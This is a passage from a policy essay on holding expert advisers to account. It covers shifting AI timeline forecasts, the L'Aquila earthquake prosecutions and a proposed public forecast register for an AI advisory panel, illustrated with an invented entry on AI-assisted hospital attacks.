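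By then they had begun to move their dates closer again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to calculate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive model, which was less than three months old, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

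The forecasters acted well in dating these revisions, giving reasons for them and admitting that their model had failed. The revisions also show that a law should put little weight on any single date. The latest one relies heavily on METR's estimate, which has a wide range, and could be reversed if that estimate turns out too high.

The forecasts have also become harder to score. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says they now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, which makes them projections. If governments restrict AI in 2027 and the predicted systems do not appear, the forecasts will be as hard to score as Imperial's projections were after lockdown.

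### Ways to hold advisers to account

A government has at least five ways to respond when advice goes wrong, and they suit different failures.

| Form | What it can correct | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public scoring | Overconfidence about the near future | Tells little about rare events |
| Published corrections | Wrong figures and overstated wording | Fewer people see the correction than saw the claim |
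| Independent review | Poor methods and hidden assumptions | Slow, and reviewers may share the advisers' outlook |
| Loss of appointment | Concealed interests and repeated carelessness | Ministers can use it to punish unwelcome advice |
| Legal liability | Deception and gross neglect of duty | Frightens honest advisers |

The dispute over the 23,000 figure shows review and correction working together. The statistics regulator had no legal authority over the inquiry and wrote to it only as an adviser. Connah, the inquiry's secretary, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" had been "too definitive". The inquiry promised to publish the letter beside the report and to check statistics in its summaries more strictly. Connah did not accept that learning what the model had compared changed the inquiry's position, because the original paper had not made the comparison clear.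 The regulator wrote three months after the report came out, and many people who saw the headline will never see the letter. Even so, the exchange took very little effort and made the next eight reports likely to be more careful.

Dismissal should depend on an adviser's conduct. Ferguson stepped back from SAGE in May 2020 after breaking distancing rules, not because of his forecasts. If one bad forecast could end an appointment, advisers would learn to give ranges as wide as the one for variant CJD, even when they could justify narrower ones.

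### The L'Aquila trials

Italy used the harshest form of accountability after an earthquake in L'Aquila. In early 2009, a long series of small tremors alarmed people in the city. On 31 March, the government's Civil Protection Department brought six scientists there for a short meeting. Before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed when the reporter suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine. Six days later, the earthquake killed 309 people.

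Prosecutors charged the six scientists and De Bernardinis with manslaughter, arguing that the group had assessed the risk carelessly and reassured the public. Some residents usually spent the night outdoors after a tremor, and relatives testified that the reassurance had persuaded victims to stay inside. The prosecutors did not accuse anyone of failing to predict the earthquake, which no scientist could have done, although foreign reports often described the case that way.

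In October 2012 a court sentenced all seven to six years in prison. The head of Italy's national risk commission resigned the next day, saying that its members could not work calmly under such conditions. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists. It partly upheld De Bernardinis's conviction and reduced his sentence to a suspended two-year term. The supreme court confirmed both decisions a year later.

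Unlike the first court, the appeal court distinguished the scientists' conduct from an official's. The scientists had given uncertain opinions at a meeting, while the official had turned "we cannot predict an earthquake" into "there is no danger", using a claim about energy that seismologists reject. British ministers had similarly dropped the conditions from the BSE advice, though nobody prosecuted them. The relatives had a real grievance, because no other procedure had established who was responsible for the reassurance.

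Prosecution was a poor way to judge the advice. It took more than six years, and six people faced the threat of prison before they were cleared. Prosecution also gives advisers a reason to exaggerate. If they can go to prison for a missed disaster but not for a false alarm, their safest course is to warn about everything, and the public will soon stop listening. Governments should prosecute only advisers or officials who lie, hide evidence or ignore a clear duty.

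### A forecast register for an AI panel

A panel can settle most of these questions beforehand by keeping a public register of its forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and recording how accurate each kind of forecaster has been. A register could apply the same idea to official advice. The entry below is an invented example.

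| Part of the entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Statement | Before the end of 2027, an AI-assisted attack will make at least five English hospitals cancel operations on the same day |
| Type | Forecast. It becomes a projection if a new security law for hospitals takes effect first |
| Estimates | Adviser A 10%, Adviser B 1% |
| Assumptions | Hospitals keep their present software; the best AI agents remain available to the public |
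| First indicator, by 30 June 2027 | An agent completes a practice attack on a copy of a hospital network without help (A 70%, B 20%) |
| Second indicator, by 30 June 2027 | Police find that an agent carried out most of a real attack on a British hospital (A 60%, B 15%) |
| Review | 1 July 2027, or within 14 days if an assumption fails |
| Who decides the result | A statistician outside the panel and the health ministry |

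Suppose that by July the practice attack has succeeded but police have found no real case. The success favours A by 3.5 to 1. The lack of a real case favours B, because A had given that result a 40% chance and B 85%. Together the two results favour A by about 1.6 to 1. This is modest evidence, but it is already stronger than the evidence for B that four quiet years would provide. If police had also found a real case, the results would have favoured A by 14 to 1, or by less if one made the other more likely.

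The indicators matter most for distant risks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction but said that intermediate predictions would have helped. It supplied a testable definition of AGI and put the chance of reaching it by early 2027 at about 6%. A panel should also write down what would change its verdict on any forecast still open. *Situational Awareness*, a two-year scorecard for an influential essay of the same name, does this for every prediction it grades.

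Three rules would make the scores fair. Every adviser should answer every question, or cautious advisers will choose only easy ones. The register should include a "no change" forecast and a simple trend line, so readers can see whether the experts do better than either. The panel should publish individual scores only after about 20 results, because a score based on a few answers mostly reflects luck.

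Each part of the process also needs someone responsible for it. The advisers are responsible for their estimates and reasons, the secretariat for clear wording and for leaving old entries unaltered, and whoever runs the tests for the indicators. The minister is responsible for the decision and for describing the advice accurately.

This division helps when something goes wrong. If hospitals suffer an attack that Adviser B had given a 1% chance, B has made a bad forecast or been unlucky, and should explain the reasoning and accept the score. If B had hidden a contract with a company that sells AI agents, or left out a failed test, the panel should consider removing B for that conduct, whether or not the attack happened.

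A minister who told parliament that "experts see no risk" would be at fault even if both advisers had forecast perfectly. Governments can also misuse forecasts to exaggerate a danger. On 31 October 2020, as the British government announced a second lockdown, officials showed the public a chart in which deaths reached 4,000 a day. The scenario was several weeks old and assumed no new restrictions. Modellers already had lower figures. With a register, a journalist could have found the scenario's date, its assumption and the newer estimate during the press conference.
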